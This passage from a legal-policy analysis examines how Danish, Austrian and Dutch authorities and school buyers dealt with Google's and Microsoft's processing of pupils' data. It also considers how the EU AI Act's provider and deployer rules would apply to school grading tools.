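The ban did not last. On 8 September, after Helsingør had identified where its use had been unlawful and which risks it had not reduced, Datatilsynet suspended it. Graugaard later remembered the ban as lasting about three months, but by the dates of the decisions it was in force for eight weeks, partly during the summer holiday. In its place came four orders, which Datatilsynet's *Brug af Google Chromebooks og Workspace for Education* (2024) sets out in full. Helsingør had to:

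1. get its contract with Google amended, so that it at least showed where Google acted as a controller and for what purposes, and so that intended transfers to countries without adequate protection complied with the GDPR;
2. describe the data flows through the whole set of products, and identify the personal data that went to Google;
3. update its DPIA with every risk found along the way, and consult the regulator about high risks it could not reduce;
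4. submit a dated plan for anything it could not make lawful by 3 November 2022.

By 24 October Datatilsynet had sent the same four orders to 52 more municipalities, from Aarhus and Odense, two of the country's largest cities, to the island of Læsø, which has fewer than 2,000 inhabitants. Frank had explained in the summer that the ban covered Helsingør alone simply because the first complaint came from there.

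KL answered for all of them on 3 November. Datatilsynet kept the ban suspended while it read the material and expected to finish by the end of the year. KL then found it needed to correct and extend its answer. It asked for more time in December and again in March 2023, received a reminder in June, and sent the final version, with 32 annexes, on 30 June 2023. Datatilsynet took another seven months to decide. Pupils used the laptops throughout, so from September 2022 the orders created paperwork for the municipalities but did not reduce teaching time.

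The paperwork did establish which role Google had for each product, which KL and Google worked out between them. None of the 53 municipalities had known this when they bought the product. The table shows Google's role for pupils' documents and messages and for diagnostic data.

| Product | Pupils' documents and messages | Diagnostic data |
|---|---|---|
| ChromeOS, the laptop's operating system | Google is controller | Google is controller |
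| Chrome browser | Google is controller | Google is controller |
| Chrome Education Upgrade, the licence for managing the laptops | Google is processor | Google is controller |
| Workspace for Education | Google is processor | Google is controller |

Helsingør's risk assessment assumed that Google was its data processor, but Google decided for itself the purposes of most of the data processing on the laptop. The municipalities had no contract with Google for the operating system or the browser. Google's general consumer terms applied instead, and Google concludes those with the individual user, here a pupil or the pupil's parents. The municipalities were therefore requiring children to use a computer on terms that they had not agreed to themselves.

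KL also obtained draft contract clauses in which Google promised not to use documents in Workspace for marketing or to improve any of its products. Google would use Workspace diagnostic data to improve only Workspace and any other Google cloud services that the municipality used. Datatilsynet acknowledged that the municipalities' work had changed both the services and the contract terms. It considered the order to map the data flows fulfilled, but warned that the arrangement's complexity was itself a risk, because a small change in a product or a contract could have consequences that a municipality would miss.

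### The line between permitted and unlawful purposes

The decision of 30 January 2024 dealt only with passing data to Google as a controller and left the other questions for later. It used Google's own division of its purposes into "original" ones, which Google described as inseparable from providing the service, and additional "derived" ones.

| Purpose | Datatilsynet's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Delivering the services; improving their security and reliability; communicating with the municipalities; meeting legal obligations | Permitted |
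| Maintaining and improving Workspace, ChromeOS and the Chrome browser | No legal basis |
| Measuring the performance of ChromeOS and the browser | No legal basis |
| Developing new features and services in ChromeOS and the browser | No legal basis |

A public authority may process personal data when it needs to for a task the law gives it. Danish law makes municipalities responsible for public schools and for choosing teaching materials, and since 1993 it has treated computing as part of every subject. Datatilsynet interpreted these provisions broadly and concluded that a municipality that may choose digital tools may also pass on the data the supplier needs to run them safely, since suppliers now deliver software that way.

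KL argued that the derived purposes were lawful too. In its view, the municipalities only needed a legal basis for passing on data to get the service delivered, and what Google did with the data afterwards was a separate question. It added that software would soon be out of date if suppliers could not improve it, and that schools could not prepare pupils for the future with outdated tools. Datatilsynet rejected this separation because the contract itself set out the derived purposes. A municipality that knows, when it transfers data, what the recipient will do with it must have a legal basis for all of those uses.

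The regulator partly agreed that the tools needed improvement, since teaching tools have to keep up with the times. But Google was also developing ChromeOS and the browser in general, which it offers to everyone, so the work strengthened its own market position. The data came from children who had no choice about using the tools. Nothing in the school law or its preparatory documents suggested that Parliament had meant to allow this in 1993, and a government digital strategy could not replace a statute.

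Google's best counter-argument was that its engineers were not interested in individual pupils and looked only at large datasets keyed to pseudonymous identifiers, for example to compare how often features failed in different countries. Datatilsynet accepted that this was less intrusive, so a less explicit law would have been enough to authorize it, but it found no such law. The finding was about legal authority more than harm, and Parliament could have reversed it with a short amendment. A country with a differently worded school law might draw the line elsewhere under the same GDPR.

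It is also hard to tell from outside whether Google is using the data only for permitted purposes, because much of it would go to Google either way. Google told KL that it first receives all of this data for the original purposes and then also uses it for the derived ones. A crash report can help keep the service reliable, which is permitted, and help design the next version of the browser, which is not.

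Datatilsynet suggested three ways to comply:

- the municipalities could stop passing on data for the derived purposes, which would probably require Google to build a technical means of cutting off those flows;
- Google could refrain from using the data for those purposes;
- Parliament could create a sufficiently clear legal basis.

A municipality could not do any of the three on its own unless it gave up the product. The municipalities had until 1 March 2024 to explain which they would pursue, and until 1 August to comply.

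### Changing the law or changing Google

KL first sought a legislative solution, writing to the government on 7 February to ask for a legal basis for passing data to IT suppliers. Nobody answered, so it repeated the request to three ministers on 9 April, according to its *Opfølgning vedr. retsgrundlag for videregivelse af data* (2024). Suppliers and industry representatives also supported finding a solution, and their open letter, *Vi skal finde en vej frem fra Chromebook-sagen* (2024), predicted far-reaching and unintended consequences for public IT. When a member of parliament asked for a guarantee that schools could plan the coming year, Digitaliseringsministeriet expressed sympathy and said the government was working on it (*Svar på spørgsmål stillet af Dina Raabjerg (KF)*, 2024).

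At Parliament's round table on 11 June, Johan Busse, chair of the Danish Data Ethics Council, argued against legalising the data use. In slides that Parliament published, he wrote that even innocent-looking data can be exploited, that parents would have to choose between their child's privacy and the public school, and that the state might lose if someone challenged the law in court. He also asked what suppliers would want next.

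Changing supplier would not have helped much. In February 2024 Datatilsynet said that schools moving to Microsoft 365 would face a "corresponding issue" about passing data to the supplier, according to IAPP's *Denmark's DPA explains system migration concerns following Chromebook case* (2024).

In May the ministers promised KL a reply by 1 July. Before they replied, KL announced in early June that Google had agreed not to use the data for the purposes the regulator had found unlawful, which was the second of the three routes. Frank told DK Nyt that this would solve the problem identified in January if the municipalities had sensible ways of checking that Google kept its word.

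Datatilsynet accepted the solution, with conditions, in a letter to KL on 10 July 2024. Justitsministeriet's *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 211 (Alm. del)* (2024), an answer to Parliament, includes the regulator's own account of the conditions. Each municipality had to follow KL's recommendations and close any service that processed data in a country without protection essentially equivalent to the EU's, including where the supplier's maintenance staff worked there. No term affecting the data could be vague or secret. If Google changed its terms, a municipality had to be able to stop the processing before the contractual notice period ran out. A controller that could not explain to parents who processed the data, and how, would normally be unable to prove compliance.

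These conditions are demanding, and most fall on the municipality. They also show that little of the change was technical. The agreement concerns what Google does with data after receiving it, and a pupil opening a Chromebook in August 2024 would have noticed no difference. Neither the regulator's account of its letter nor DK Nyt's reports mention a technical test of whether the disputed uses had stopped.

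### Opinion 22/2024 and the decision of January 2026

One question from the original orders was still unresolved. Google uses other companies to help provide its services, and some of them work outside the EU. Datatilsynet asked the European Data Protection Board how much a controller must know and document about a chain of such companies.

In Opinion 22/2024, adopted in October 2024, the Board answered that a controller should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor readily available, however long the chain is. The controller must also be able to show that each one offers sufficient guarantees. It may rely on information from its main processor and check in more depth where the risk is higher, but it remains responsible. If a sub-processor sends data outside the European Economic Area, the controller should be able to show the regulator the legal ground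 for the transfer. These rules also apply to small municipalities such as Læsø.

On 29 January 2026, Datatilsynet expressed serious criticism of 51 of the municipalities because they had not adequately considered and documented how Google's sub-processors outside the EU could lawfully handle the data. According to Goldschmieding, they had breached the principles of lawful and transparent processing and the rules on the controller's responsibility and its use of processors. Datatilsynet issued no new ban or order, but it warned that municipalities that had not configured Google's products as KL specified were probably still passing on data without a legal basis. It also warned that hiring a processor whose sub-processors could not guarantee protection equivalent to the EU's would probably be unlawful.

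In its first warning, eighteen months after accepting the 2024 solution, the regulator treated the solution's legality as dependent on settings that each municipality had to choose. It had taken a similar position in 2020, when the issue was YouTube.

DK Nyt explained that the number of municipalities fell from 53 to 52 because the January 2024 decision had included Ærø, another island, by mistake. Goldschmieding gives no reason for the further drop to 51.

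On the same day, Datatilsynet answered a question from the municipalities' joint secretariat for supervising data processors about cloud contracts, which often reserve a right to transfer data abroad in special cases. According to Goldschmieding's digest, the regulator said that a controller that accepts such an open-ended clause may also be accepting the transfers, and could be criminally liable for them. It advised controllers to have unclear clauses removed or to instruct the processor expressly not to rely on them. This is sound advice for a buyer with bargaining power, but it is unclear whether Denmark would ever prosecute a municipality over a clause in a standard contract.

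The transfers also depend on politics. In 2022 Google relied on the EU's standard contract clauses for sending data to the United States and looked forward to a new transatlantic framework, which the European Commission approved in July 2023. That framework greatly weakened the 2022 finding about American support staff. If it were lost, every Danish municipality would face the question again, however carefully it had documented its use. The framework also does not resolve the 2026 warning, which covers sub-processors in any country outside the EU and the European Economic Area.

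### What moved Google

The ban on Helsingør alone got little from Google except a statement that the ban did not concern the company. It mattered because it showed the other municipalities what could happen to them, and because KL then joined the case.

KL's work from autumn 2022 to summer 2023 produced the map of roles and some narrower contract terms. KL neither sought nor won the most important concession, which concerned Google's use of pupils' data for product development. Although KL represented the buyers, its June 2023 answer defended this use as lawful and useful to schools, and in April 2024 it was still asking ministers to legalise it.

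The January 2024 order was different. It named the purposes that had to stop, set a deadline just before the new school year, and applied to all the municipalities together. Google conceded in a little over four months. It could have waited for the ministers' reply in July, which might have made a concession unnecessary, so the deadline probably influenced it more than the prospect of a new law. It is impossible to tell how much of the concession was due to the number of municipalities and how much to the precision of the finding, because the same decision combined both.

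Denmark might have received similar software changes later, even without an order. Google had already launched special versions of ChromeOS and the Chrome browser for Dutch schools in August 2023, after negotiations with the Dutch cooperatives, according to Privacy Company's *Special version of Chromebooks for Dutch education sector* (2024). In May 2024 a Google help page offered a "data processor mode" for ChromeOS in certain countries, "with more coming soon". Much of the engineering and legal drafting therefore existed before Google settled with KL, and the order may only have brought the change forward.

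The terms of that mode suggest that such a change may achieve less than it appears to. Google's *ChromeOS Data Processor Mode Agreement* makes Google mainly a processor, but the customer instructs it "to provide, maintain and improve the Services" and to develop updates with new functions. These purposes resemble the ones Datatilsynet had refused to accept, now written as the school's own instructions. A Danish municipality would still need a legal basis for giving them. The agreement does not show whether Danish municipalities use this mode, which would have to be checked in the text of KL's arrangement with Google.

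The concession also cost Google little, because it gave up only one use of pseudonymised data from schoolchildren in a small country and kept the customers. The case does not show what Google would have done if the order had required an expensive redesign.

### Assessment before purchase

Datatilsynet's 2024 decision already supported its later remark that assessment before purchase would have avoided the whole affair. Datatilsynet wrote that a supplier's market position, a product's functions and the fact that it is a standard product do not excuse a failure to comply. A tender must also do more than state in a single line that the solution has to obey data protection law. It should turn the risks that the authority has identified into specific requirements.

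The law clearly supports the regulator, but the claim that an honest assessment before purchase would have avoided the affair is weaker. A single municipality that had asked Google in 2018 not to use pupils' data for product development would probably have received the standard contract. Microsoft posed a similar problem. The University of Copenhagen's *New research warns of digital dependency in primary schools* (2025) describes Danish schools as having become dependent on Google technologies. For a municipality in that position, an honest assessment would have meant doing without the software, which few would have chosen.

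The claim is much more plausible for municipalities acting together. If half the country's municipalities had asked the same questions through KL before signing, they would have had roughly the leverage they had in 2024, without having to protect lessons already built around the product. Datatilsynet conceded that the failure was old and general. Denmark has had nearly identical rules since 2000, and controllers had not demanded enough of their suppliers.

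### Orders to deployers under the AI Act

The Danish case suggests that if an authority orders one school or municipality, as a deployer, to comply, it will get better documentation. The case also suggests that the authority may get the product changed if it sends the same order to many of them, names the fault and sets a deadline. Two differences between data protection law and the AI Act affect this inference.

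The GDPR let Datatilsynet put pressure on Google through orders to municipalities, a mechanism the AI Act mostly lacks. A municipality needs a legal basis for every purpose it knows about, so Google's purposes made the municipalities' own conduct unlawful. Under the AI Act, a deployer does not break the law merely because the provider trained or tested its system badly. The deployer's duties concern use, so an order to a school has less influence on the software's design. The authority also has less need for such orders, since it can address the provider directly.

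The other difference is that schools can do without a grading tool more easily than they could do without Chromebooks, which should make orders easier to enforce. Datatilsynet lifted its ban within weeks of the start of term, when schools had little to fall back on. If an authority suspends a grading tool, teachers can still mark essays. This holds only while schools keep the capacity to mark without the tool, and it may not hold if the supplier builds grading into a classroom suite and schools cannot switch it off separately.

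The line between permitted and unlawful purposes will carry over more directly, because the GDPR also applies to AI tools. Using pupils' essays to improve a supplier's grading model for all its customers is very close to a derived purpose, and essays reveal more about pupils than crash reports do. Under current Danish school law, a municipality would probably have no basis for agreeing to this use. At the 2024 round table, the law professor Motzfeldt presented slides linking the Chromebook cases to the demand for data to develop AI.

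Independent measurement of what Google does with Danish pupils' diagnostic data is missing, and it would show whether the 2024 order changed the software or only the contract. Datatilsynet's inspection plan for 2026 includes large data processors, and an inspection of Google would come close to providing that evidence. For the AI Act, the key test will be the first order to a school or municipality over a high-risk system after December 2027, and in particular whether the provider then corrects the system for all its customers or only for the one that received the order.

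## Who answers for the software: Austria's decisions on Microsoft 365 Education

The Danish regulator reached Google only through Google's customers. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (DSB), gave orders directly to Microsoft, and in one case also to a school and the education ministry. The orders came in response to two complaints about Microsoft 365 Education that noyb filed on 4 June 2024. One concerned a pupil's right to see the data that the software had collected about her. The other concerned tracking cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser, which let a company recognise the user later.

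### A request that nobody answered in full

The access case concerned a girl at a federal secondary school who had an email address and cloud storage in Microsoft 365. According to the decision by DSB (2025), her father asked for her data in August and October 2023. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people the right to a copy of their data and to know why the controller processes it, who receives it and how long it is kept. The school and the ministry replied with general information about the software. Microsoft referred the father to the software's operator, meaning the school.

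After noyb complained, the school, the regional education board and the ministry jointly told the DSB that Microsoft was a processor, though it used some data for its own "legitimate business operations". They said head teachers were responsible for their own schools and the ministry for the IT equipment of federal schools. Microsoft said its Irish subsidiary was the processor and its American parent was only a sub-processor. On these accounts, Microsoft had no duty to explain the cookies to the pupil, although it knew what they did and the bodies with that duty did not.

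*C079-01 Microsoft Corporation*, noyb's log of the case, records that Microsoft said in November 2024 that it would not be available for a hearing until March 2025. noyb objected that the DSB ought to decide within six months and sent a list of Microsoft staff the DSB could summon. The DSB held the hearing without Microsoft on 16 January 2025 and questioned the company's representatives separately on 4 April. It issued its decision in October 2025, sixteen months after the complaint and just over two years after the father's first request.

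### What the ministry did not know

The ministry was a large customer that had negotiated a framework agreement with Microsoft's Irish subsidiary on behalf of the Austrian state. In 2018 the head of the girl's school chose Microsoft from several cloud suppliers that the ministry offered. According to a privacy notice on the ministry's website, the potential users include 1.2 million pupils, 120,000 teachers and 6,000 schools, and public data centres could not yet run every service, such as pupils' mailboxes, at that scale.

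At the hearing, the ministry's representatives could not tell the DSB which cookies the software set or why. They also could not explain some of the purposes for which Microsoft used data on its own account, such as "business modelling". The DSB therefore found as a fact that neither the school nor the ministry had complete information on these points when the agreement was negotiated. It noted that the representatives had tried to answer fully, and it formed the impression that Microsoft had not disclosed everything during the negotiations.

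The remark about Microsoft's disclosure is weaker evidence than the rest because it is only an impression the DSB formed at a hearing Microsoft did not attend. The ministry's ignorance is well established, since its own representatives demonstrated it.

The pupil's side supplied the detailed evidence about the cookies by recording technical logs while she used the software. The DSB checked noyb's explanation of the cookies against two public databases and found that it matched. When the DSB asked the other parties to respond, they offered no substantive rebuttal. The logs also contained the names of LinkedIn, OpenAI and Xandr, an advertising technology company that Microsoft owns. The DSB did not find that Microsoft had sent them the girl's data, but it criticised all the controllers for failing to explain why the names appeared.

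Microsoft had given assurances on both subjects in an FAQ for Austrian schools on the ministry's website, stating that it did not collect pupils' data for advertising or pass data to third parties. When the DSB relied on an FAQ for schools as evidence of why Microsoft used data, the company replied that it was only a "customer-oriented marketing FAQ paper". The DSB rejected this reply because Microsoft had published the information itself and had admitted in the proceedings that it used data for some of its own business purposes. A buyer cannot safely base an assessment on a document that the supplier may later describe as marketing.

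### Three controllers and their orders

The DSB had to decide who was a controller, because pupils' rights under the GDPR, including access, apply against controllers.

Austrian law names the head of each school as controller for the lawfulness of the processing and for pupils' rights, and the ministry as controller for the IT systems it provides. The DSB held that nobody can be a controller for only one aspect of the GDPR, such as security, so it treated the school and the ministry as joint controllers. Pupils may therefore exercise their rights against either one, whatever the two have agreed between themselves. The DSB dismissed the complaint against the regional education board because the board had no influence on the framework agreement or on the use of the software.

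Microsoft's role depended on what it did with the data. The DSB accepted that the company might be a processor or sub-processor when it only provided the software. But Microsoft also used personal data for internal reporting, business modelling, fighting fraud and cyberattacks, and improving features such as accessibility and energy efficiency. It was a controller for these purposes because it pursued them in its own interest. Microsoft must also have decided to set the cookies, since the school and the ministry did not know about them. In Denmark, KL and Google had negotiated a similar division of roles.

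Microsoft argued that it used only pseudonymous identifiers to produce aggregate statistics. The DSB answered that Microsoft must receive the data before it can remove the link to a person, and that removing the link is itself processing. Microsoft had also explained general terms such as "business operations" with other general terms. The DSB found these explanations too abstract, as the GDPR requires clear language, especially for children.

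| Addressee | What the DSB ordered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| School and ministry | Give the pupil her documents and messages, log data, cookie data and details of what went to Microsoft | 10 weeks |
| School and ministry | Complete the privacy information, including a description of the cookies | 10 weeks |
| Microsoft | Give the pupil the data it had used for its own purposes, explain those purposes comprehensibly, and state whether any data went to companies such as LinkedIn, OpenAI or Xandr | 4 weeks |
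| School, ministry and Microsoft | Check whether they still hold data from technically unnecessary cookies linked to her account, and delete any they find | 10 weeks |

The DSB named four cookies as unnecessary in any event: MC1, FPC, MSFPC and MicrosoftApplicationsTelemetryDeviceId. It gave the school and the ministry the longer deadline because they would probably have to get the information from Microsoft. It did not accept lack of access to the data as an excuse, because Microsoft had a duty to help the school and the ministry whether it was a joint controller or a processor. But their responsibility ended when Microsoft received the data and began to use it for its own purposes.

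The orders covered one pupil's account. The DSB imposed no fine and did not find the product unlawful as a whole. It found no unlawful processing where the software served only school purposes.

### The order to stop tracking

The DSB decided the cookie case on 21 January 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Austrian Data Protection Authority issued its ruling following investigation into Microsoft* (2026), an English summary, reports that Microsoft had processed a pupil's data through tracking cookies without a legal basis and without the consent that Austrian telecommunications law requires. The DSB gave Microsoft four weeks to stop using unnecessary cookies to track her for analytics, telemetry (data software sends back about how it runs) and advertising. The access decision covered data Microsoft had already collected, while this order applied to future tracking.

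noyb had argued that Microsoft must be the controller because nobody had commissioned the tracking, as noyb notes in its log of the case. This is a simple and strong argument, because a school cannot have given instructions about something it did not know existed.

The order protects only the complainant, and Microsoft could comply by changing how it treats a single account. noyb expected far-reaching consequences because millions of pupils, employees and officials across Europe use Microsoft 365, but it is uncertain how much the order changed for other pupils. Any other Austrian pupil who wanted the same protection would have to complain too or rely on Microsoft making the change for everyone. The Danish order of January 2024 covered far more pupils.

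### Why Microsoft pointed to Ireland

Microsoft's argument about its Irish subsidiary was partly about which regulator would handle the case. Under Article 56 of the GDPR, when a company processes data across borders within the EU, the regulator in the country of its main establishment leads the investigation and drafts the decision, and the other regulators concerned can object. This rule, known as the one-stop shop, spares companies from answering to some thirty regulators about the same processing. According to its annual report for 2025, DSB opened one-stop-shop proceedings for 1,038 of the 1,364 cross-border complaints it counted.

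Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead regulator for many American technology companies. If Microsoft Ireland had been responsible for Microsoft 365 Education, the DPC would probably have led the case, and the DSB could have commented on its draft decision. noyb had anticipated this and expressly directed its access complaint at the American parent, Microsoft Corporation.

According to noyb, a campaign group, American companies regularly claim Irish jurisdiction because the DPC is known to hardly enforce the law. The DPC's €390 million fine on Meta is evidence against the strongest form of that claim, although other regulators had to push for the fine. The Irish route can be slow. The DPC's *Inquiry into Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited* concerned someone who had asked Microsoft for access to their data in August 2020, and the decision came about five years later, in September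 2025. The Austrian pupil got a decision a little over two years after her father's first request. Two cases are too few to establish a general difference in speed, but they show how much longer she might have waited if Microsoft's argument for Irish jurisdiction had succeeded.

The DSB rejected the argument on the facts. Microsoft's headquarters made the group's fundamental decisions, set company policies and took part in launching products in markets such as Europe. Microsoft's representatives confirmed that the company had developed the product in the United States and still did most of the development there. They objected that Microsoft Ireland adapted the company's policies to the European market. The DSB considered that this could at most make the subsidiary a joint controller with its parent, and left that question open because Microsoft Ireland was not a party to the case.

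The DSB relied on the EU Court of Justice's broad interpretation of "controller". The Court had held that an organisation can be a controller if it sets binding rules and technical specifications for how others process data. It had also held that a body that shaped the development of a mobile app can be a controller even though another company built it. The DSB reasoned that Microsoft, which designs the software, likewise influences how it processes data.

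The conclusion also fits the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 04/2024 on the one-stop shop. The Board considers a company's European headquarters its main establishment only if the headquarters decides the purposes and means of the processing and can have those decisions carried out. If a company makes those decisions outside the EU, it has no lead regulator, and each national regulator can act in its own territory.

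The DSB's reasoning is weak where it moves from corporate strategy to data processing. It inferred partly from "general life experience" that a group of this size makes its main decisions at headquarters. This is very plausible for strategy and product launches, but it does not establish who decided to use pupils' data in Europe for business modelling. A court could ask for evidence about that decision. If the court found that Microsoft Ireland had made the decision, the case against the parent would be much weaker, and a new complaint would probably end up with the DPC.

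The DSB's reasoning could also affect many other companies, because most large American software suppliers develop their products at home and sell them in Europe through a subsidiary. If courts accept it, national regulators could act on far more school complaints without waiting for the Irish regulator. From 2 April 2027, a new EU regulation will set deadlines for some steps in cases that remain in the one-stop shop.

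### Where the two cases stand

Microsoft appealed the access decision on 11 November 2025. Such appeals go to the Federal Administrative Court, and under Austrian procedure they normally suspend the order until the court rules. The appeal is the last entry in noyb's log of the case, and the DSB's annual report describes the decision as not final. The log lists no appeal by the school or the ministry and does not record whether they gave the pupil the missing information.

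In the cookie case, Microsoft told AFP in January 2026 that it was reviewing the decision. In March, after the usual four-week appeal period had passed, noyb still listed the decision as the latest step and the case as pending. Neither log contains a court ruling, so no court has yet upheld the DSB's finding that the American parent is a controller.

### How the AI Act names the responsible company

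The DSB had to investigate who actually made decisions to determine who was a controller. The AI Act makes that investigation mostly unnecessary for high-risk systems, because the provider is the company that supplies the system under its own name. Article 16 requires the provider to put its name and contact address on the system or, where that is not possible, on its packaging or documentation. Article 13 requires the same details in the instructions for use.

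A company outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before selling a high-risk system there. If Microsoft sold a grading tool in Austria, it could still choose whether the parent or the Irish subsidiary was the provider. The choice would matter less than it did under the GDPR, because the AI Act has no lead regulator for most high-risk systems. Each country's market surveillance authority can act against a product sold there, subject to the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models and some systems built on them. The Austrian authority could therefore act even if the Irish subsidiary were the provider.

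Article 13 also requires the provider to tell the deployer much of what it needs to use the system properly. The instructions must describe:

- the system's intended purpose, and the accuracy that the provider has tested and the deployer can expect;
- foreseeable circumstances in which the system may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights;
- where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people, and what kind of input data it needs;
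- how people can oversee the system and interpret its output;
- how the deployer can collect and store the logs.

These duties would have helped the Austrian ministry only partly. The ministry would have learned how accurately a grading tool marks essays by pupils who speak German as a second language, but not which cookies the tool sets or what "business modelling" means. Article 13 covers how the system performs, not how the provider uses usage data for its own purposes. A supplier could write excellent instructions for a grading tool and still track the pupils who use it. To learn about cookies and the provider's own use of data, schools will continue to depend on the GDPR and on the kind of answers the ministry received.

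Pupils will also still have to make their requests to the school. Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation from the deployer, here the school, when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them. A pupil who wanted to know why software had marked down an essay would ask the school, which would rely on the provider's instructions. The school would be in a better position than it was in the access case, because the AI Act prescribes what those instructions must contain.

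### When the school becomes the provider

Article 25 deals with companies and public bodies further along the supply chain. A deployer, distributor or anyone else takes over the provider's duties in three situations:

- it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, although a contract may allocate the duties differently;
- it substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk;
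- it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that system. It must cooperate with the new provider and supply the necessary information and technical access. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

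A provider that builds on other companies' products must also have a written agreement with each component's supplier on what information, technical access and assistance the supplier will give. Most free and open-source components are exempt, but general-purpose AI models are not. A company that builds an essay marker on another company's language model would need such an agreement. The school would still deal with one provider and would not have to work out which company had caused a mistake.

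#### A general chatbot that grades essays

If a teacher pastes her class's essays into a general chatbot, asks it to propose marks, and counts those marks towards the final grade, this use falls within point 3(b) of the AI Act's high-risk list, which covers the evaluation of learning outcomes. Whether the chatbot is itself a high-risk system depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation.

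If the chatbot company advertises the product to teachers as a way to grade work, grading is fairly clearly part of the intended purpose, so the company is the provider of a high-risk system and the school is the deployer. Forbidding grading in the terms of use would not obviously help the company, because the definition of intended purpose covers advertising as well as instructions.

The difficult case is a chatbot that its maker sells as a general assistant and never promotes for grading. Article 25 has two possible readings here.

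On the first reading, the school has become the provider by changing the chatbot's purpose. The article expressly mentions deployers and general-purpose systems, and the rule on changed purposes, unlike the one on modified systems, does not require a technical change. The school would then take on every duty of a provider, from bias testing to the CE mark. No school could do this without the chatbot company's help, and the company does not have to help if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. In that case the school would have less right to information than the Austrian ministry had, since the GDPR obliged Microsoft to assist the ministry.

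On the other reading, the school has only used the product in a way its provider did not intend. The provider's materials define the intended purpose, and a customer cannot change it by typing a different request. The chatbot would then remain outside the high-risk rules, so no provider would have high-risk duties, and the school would not have to oversee the marking or keep logs under those rules. The GDPR would still apply to the essays.

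The first reading fits the text better, because otherwise the rule on changed purposes would hardly ever apply to a deployer that did not alter the software. It also avoids leaving a high-risk use without a responsible provider. It is harsh on a teacher who has simply tried a common tool, and an authority might reasonably begin by telling the school to stop.

The answer becomes clearer as the school or municipality does more to the product:

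| Situation | Likely provider | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers use a grading tool as its maker intended | The maker | Grading is the intended purpose |
| A software company builds an essay marker on another company's model and sells it to schools | The software company | It supplies the system under its own name |
| A municipality buys a grading tool and puts its own logo on it | The municipality, unless a contract allocates the duties differently | It has rebranded a high-risk system |
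| A municipality retrains a grading tool on local essays in a way the maker did not plan for | Probably the municipality | It has probably made a substantial modification |
| A municipality sets up a general chatbot with its own marking scheme and offers it to all its schools as an essay marker | The municipality | It has given a general system a high-risk purpose |
| A teacher asks an unaltered general chatbot for marks | Disputed; the school on the more natural reading | Depends on whether use alone changes the intended purpose |

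Municipalities that set up their own assistants are probably the most exposed. Configuring a chatbot with a prompt and a marking scheme takes an afternoon, and a municipality may see it as ordinary administration of software it has already bought.

### How far this closes the Austrian gap

The AI Act closes most of the gap for products that companies sell for grading, admissions or exam monitoring. A school will know which company is the provider, the company will owe it specific information, and an authority can go to the company without first proving who makes its decisions. The GDPR still governs information about cookies and business purposes, so the outcome of Microsoft's appeal will matter there.

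For general tools, the AI Act could put schools in a worse position than data protection law does. Microsoft's contract described the company as a processor, but the DSB looked at what Microsoft did with the data and held it responsible. Under the AI Act, a supplier's own description of its product has much more legal effect. If a company writes "not for grading" in its instructions and keeps its advertising consistent with that, a school that uses its chatbot for marking may become the provider, even if the company knows that thousands of teachers use it this way. Companies therefore have an incentive to exclude grading, and the AI Act does not oblige them to check whether customers comply unless the system is already high-risk.

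Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Article 25. These could resolve the main uncertainty by stating whether using an unaltered chatbot for marking changes its intended purpose. They could also explain what happens when a company forbids a use that it can see is widespread. A final answer would still need a court judgment, probably in a case against a municipality that had built its own essay marker. Until then, a school can ask a chatbot supplier in writing whether grading is part of the product's intended purpose. A supplier that says yes will find it hard to deny later that it is the provider. If it says no, the school has a clear warning not to use the chatbot for marks.

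## Can buyers make suppliers change? The Dutch negotiations with Google and Microsoft

Austria's education ministry negotiated with Microsoft for all the country's schools and still did not know which cookies the software set. Dutch buyers paid researchers to find out such details before negotiating. The cooperatives SURF and SIVON began doing this for Google's classroom suite in 2020, and SURF has since done it for Microsoft's AI assistant.

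### How the method works

A central body first commissions a DPIA of a product that many institutions use. For Google's suite, researchers from Privacy Company ran the apps on iPhones, Android phones, Chromebooks, Macs and Windows laptops, studied which personal data Google processed, and examined Google's privacy terms. The central body then raises the high risks with the supplier. If some remain unsolved after the talks, it asks the data protection authority for advice. Every institution can accept the negotiated terms, and after the delivery date the researchers check whether the supplier has kept its promises.

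SURF and SIVON are not controllers, so they cannot take over a school's legal responsibility. For the same reason, the two cooperatives could only ask the regulator for general advice, which they did on 4 March 2021. SLM Rijk, the office that manages the Dutch central government's contracts with large software suppliers, had applied for formal prior consultation on 15 February. The regulator addressed its answer to the cooperatives' request to all Dutch educational institutions as well as to them.

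### From ten high risks to an agreement

The first DPIA covered the edition of Google Workspace sold to companies and governments. Privacy Company's *Dutch Government Consults Data Protection Authority on Privacy Risks of Google Workspace* (2021) reports ten high risks and three low ones, based on research between December 2019 and June 2020. Most of the high risks came from a disagreement over Google's role. Google accepted that it was a processor for documents and messages, but considered itself an independent controller for diagnostic data, support requests and feedback forms. The researchers replied that Google received the diagnostic data only because the government had first entrusted it with documents as a processor, so it was not free to choose its own purposes for using that data. In November 2020 Google published 17 such purposes in a privacy notice that it could amend at will.

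A parallel DPIA for the University of Groningen and the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences found the same problems in the education edition. Talks with Google ran from July 2020 to February 2021. *Update DPIA report Google Workspace for Education* (Nas and Terra, 2021) lists what the buyers gained without a regulator's help. Google limited its use of documents and messages to three purposes and granted a right to audit its compliance. It also agreed not to use school data for advertising, profiling, data analytics or market research. Eight high risks remained, and on diagnostic data Google said only that it was "willing to assess the feasibility" of a different role in the future.

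The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, replied on 31 May 2021 in its *Advies*. It declined to settle the dispute between the buyers and Google, partly because Google had not joined the request. It also criticised the DPIA, which it considered unclear about who controlled what and too brief on the risks to children, and added that the GDPR's basic principles exist so that nobody has to negotiate over the level of protection. The regulator nevertheless concluded that a controller cannot lawfully use a product if it cannot establish which data the product processes, for what purposes and on what legal basis. Institutions in that position should neither start nor continue using the product. If the talks failed, schools without sufficient safeguards had to stop using the suite entirely before the 2021/22 school year.

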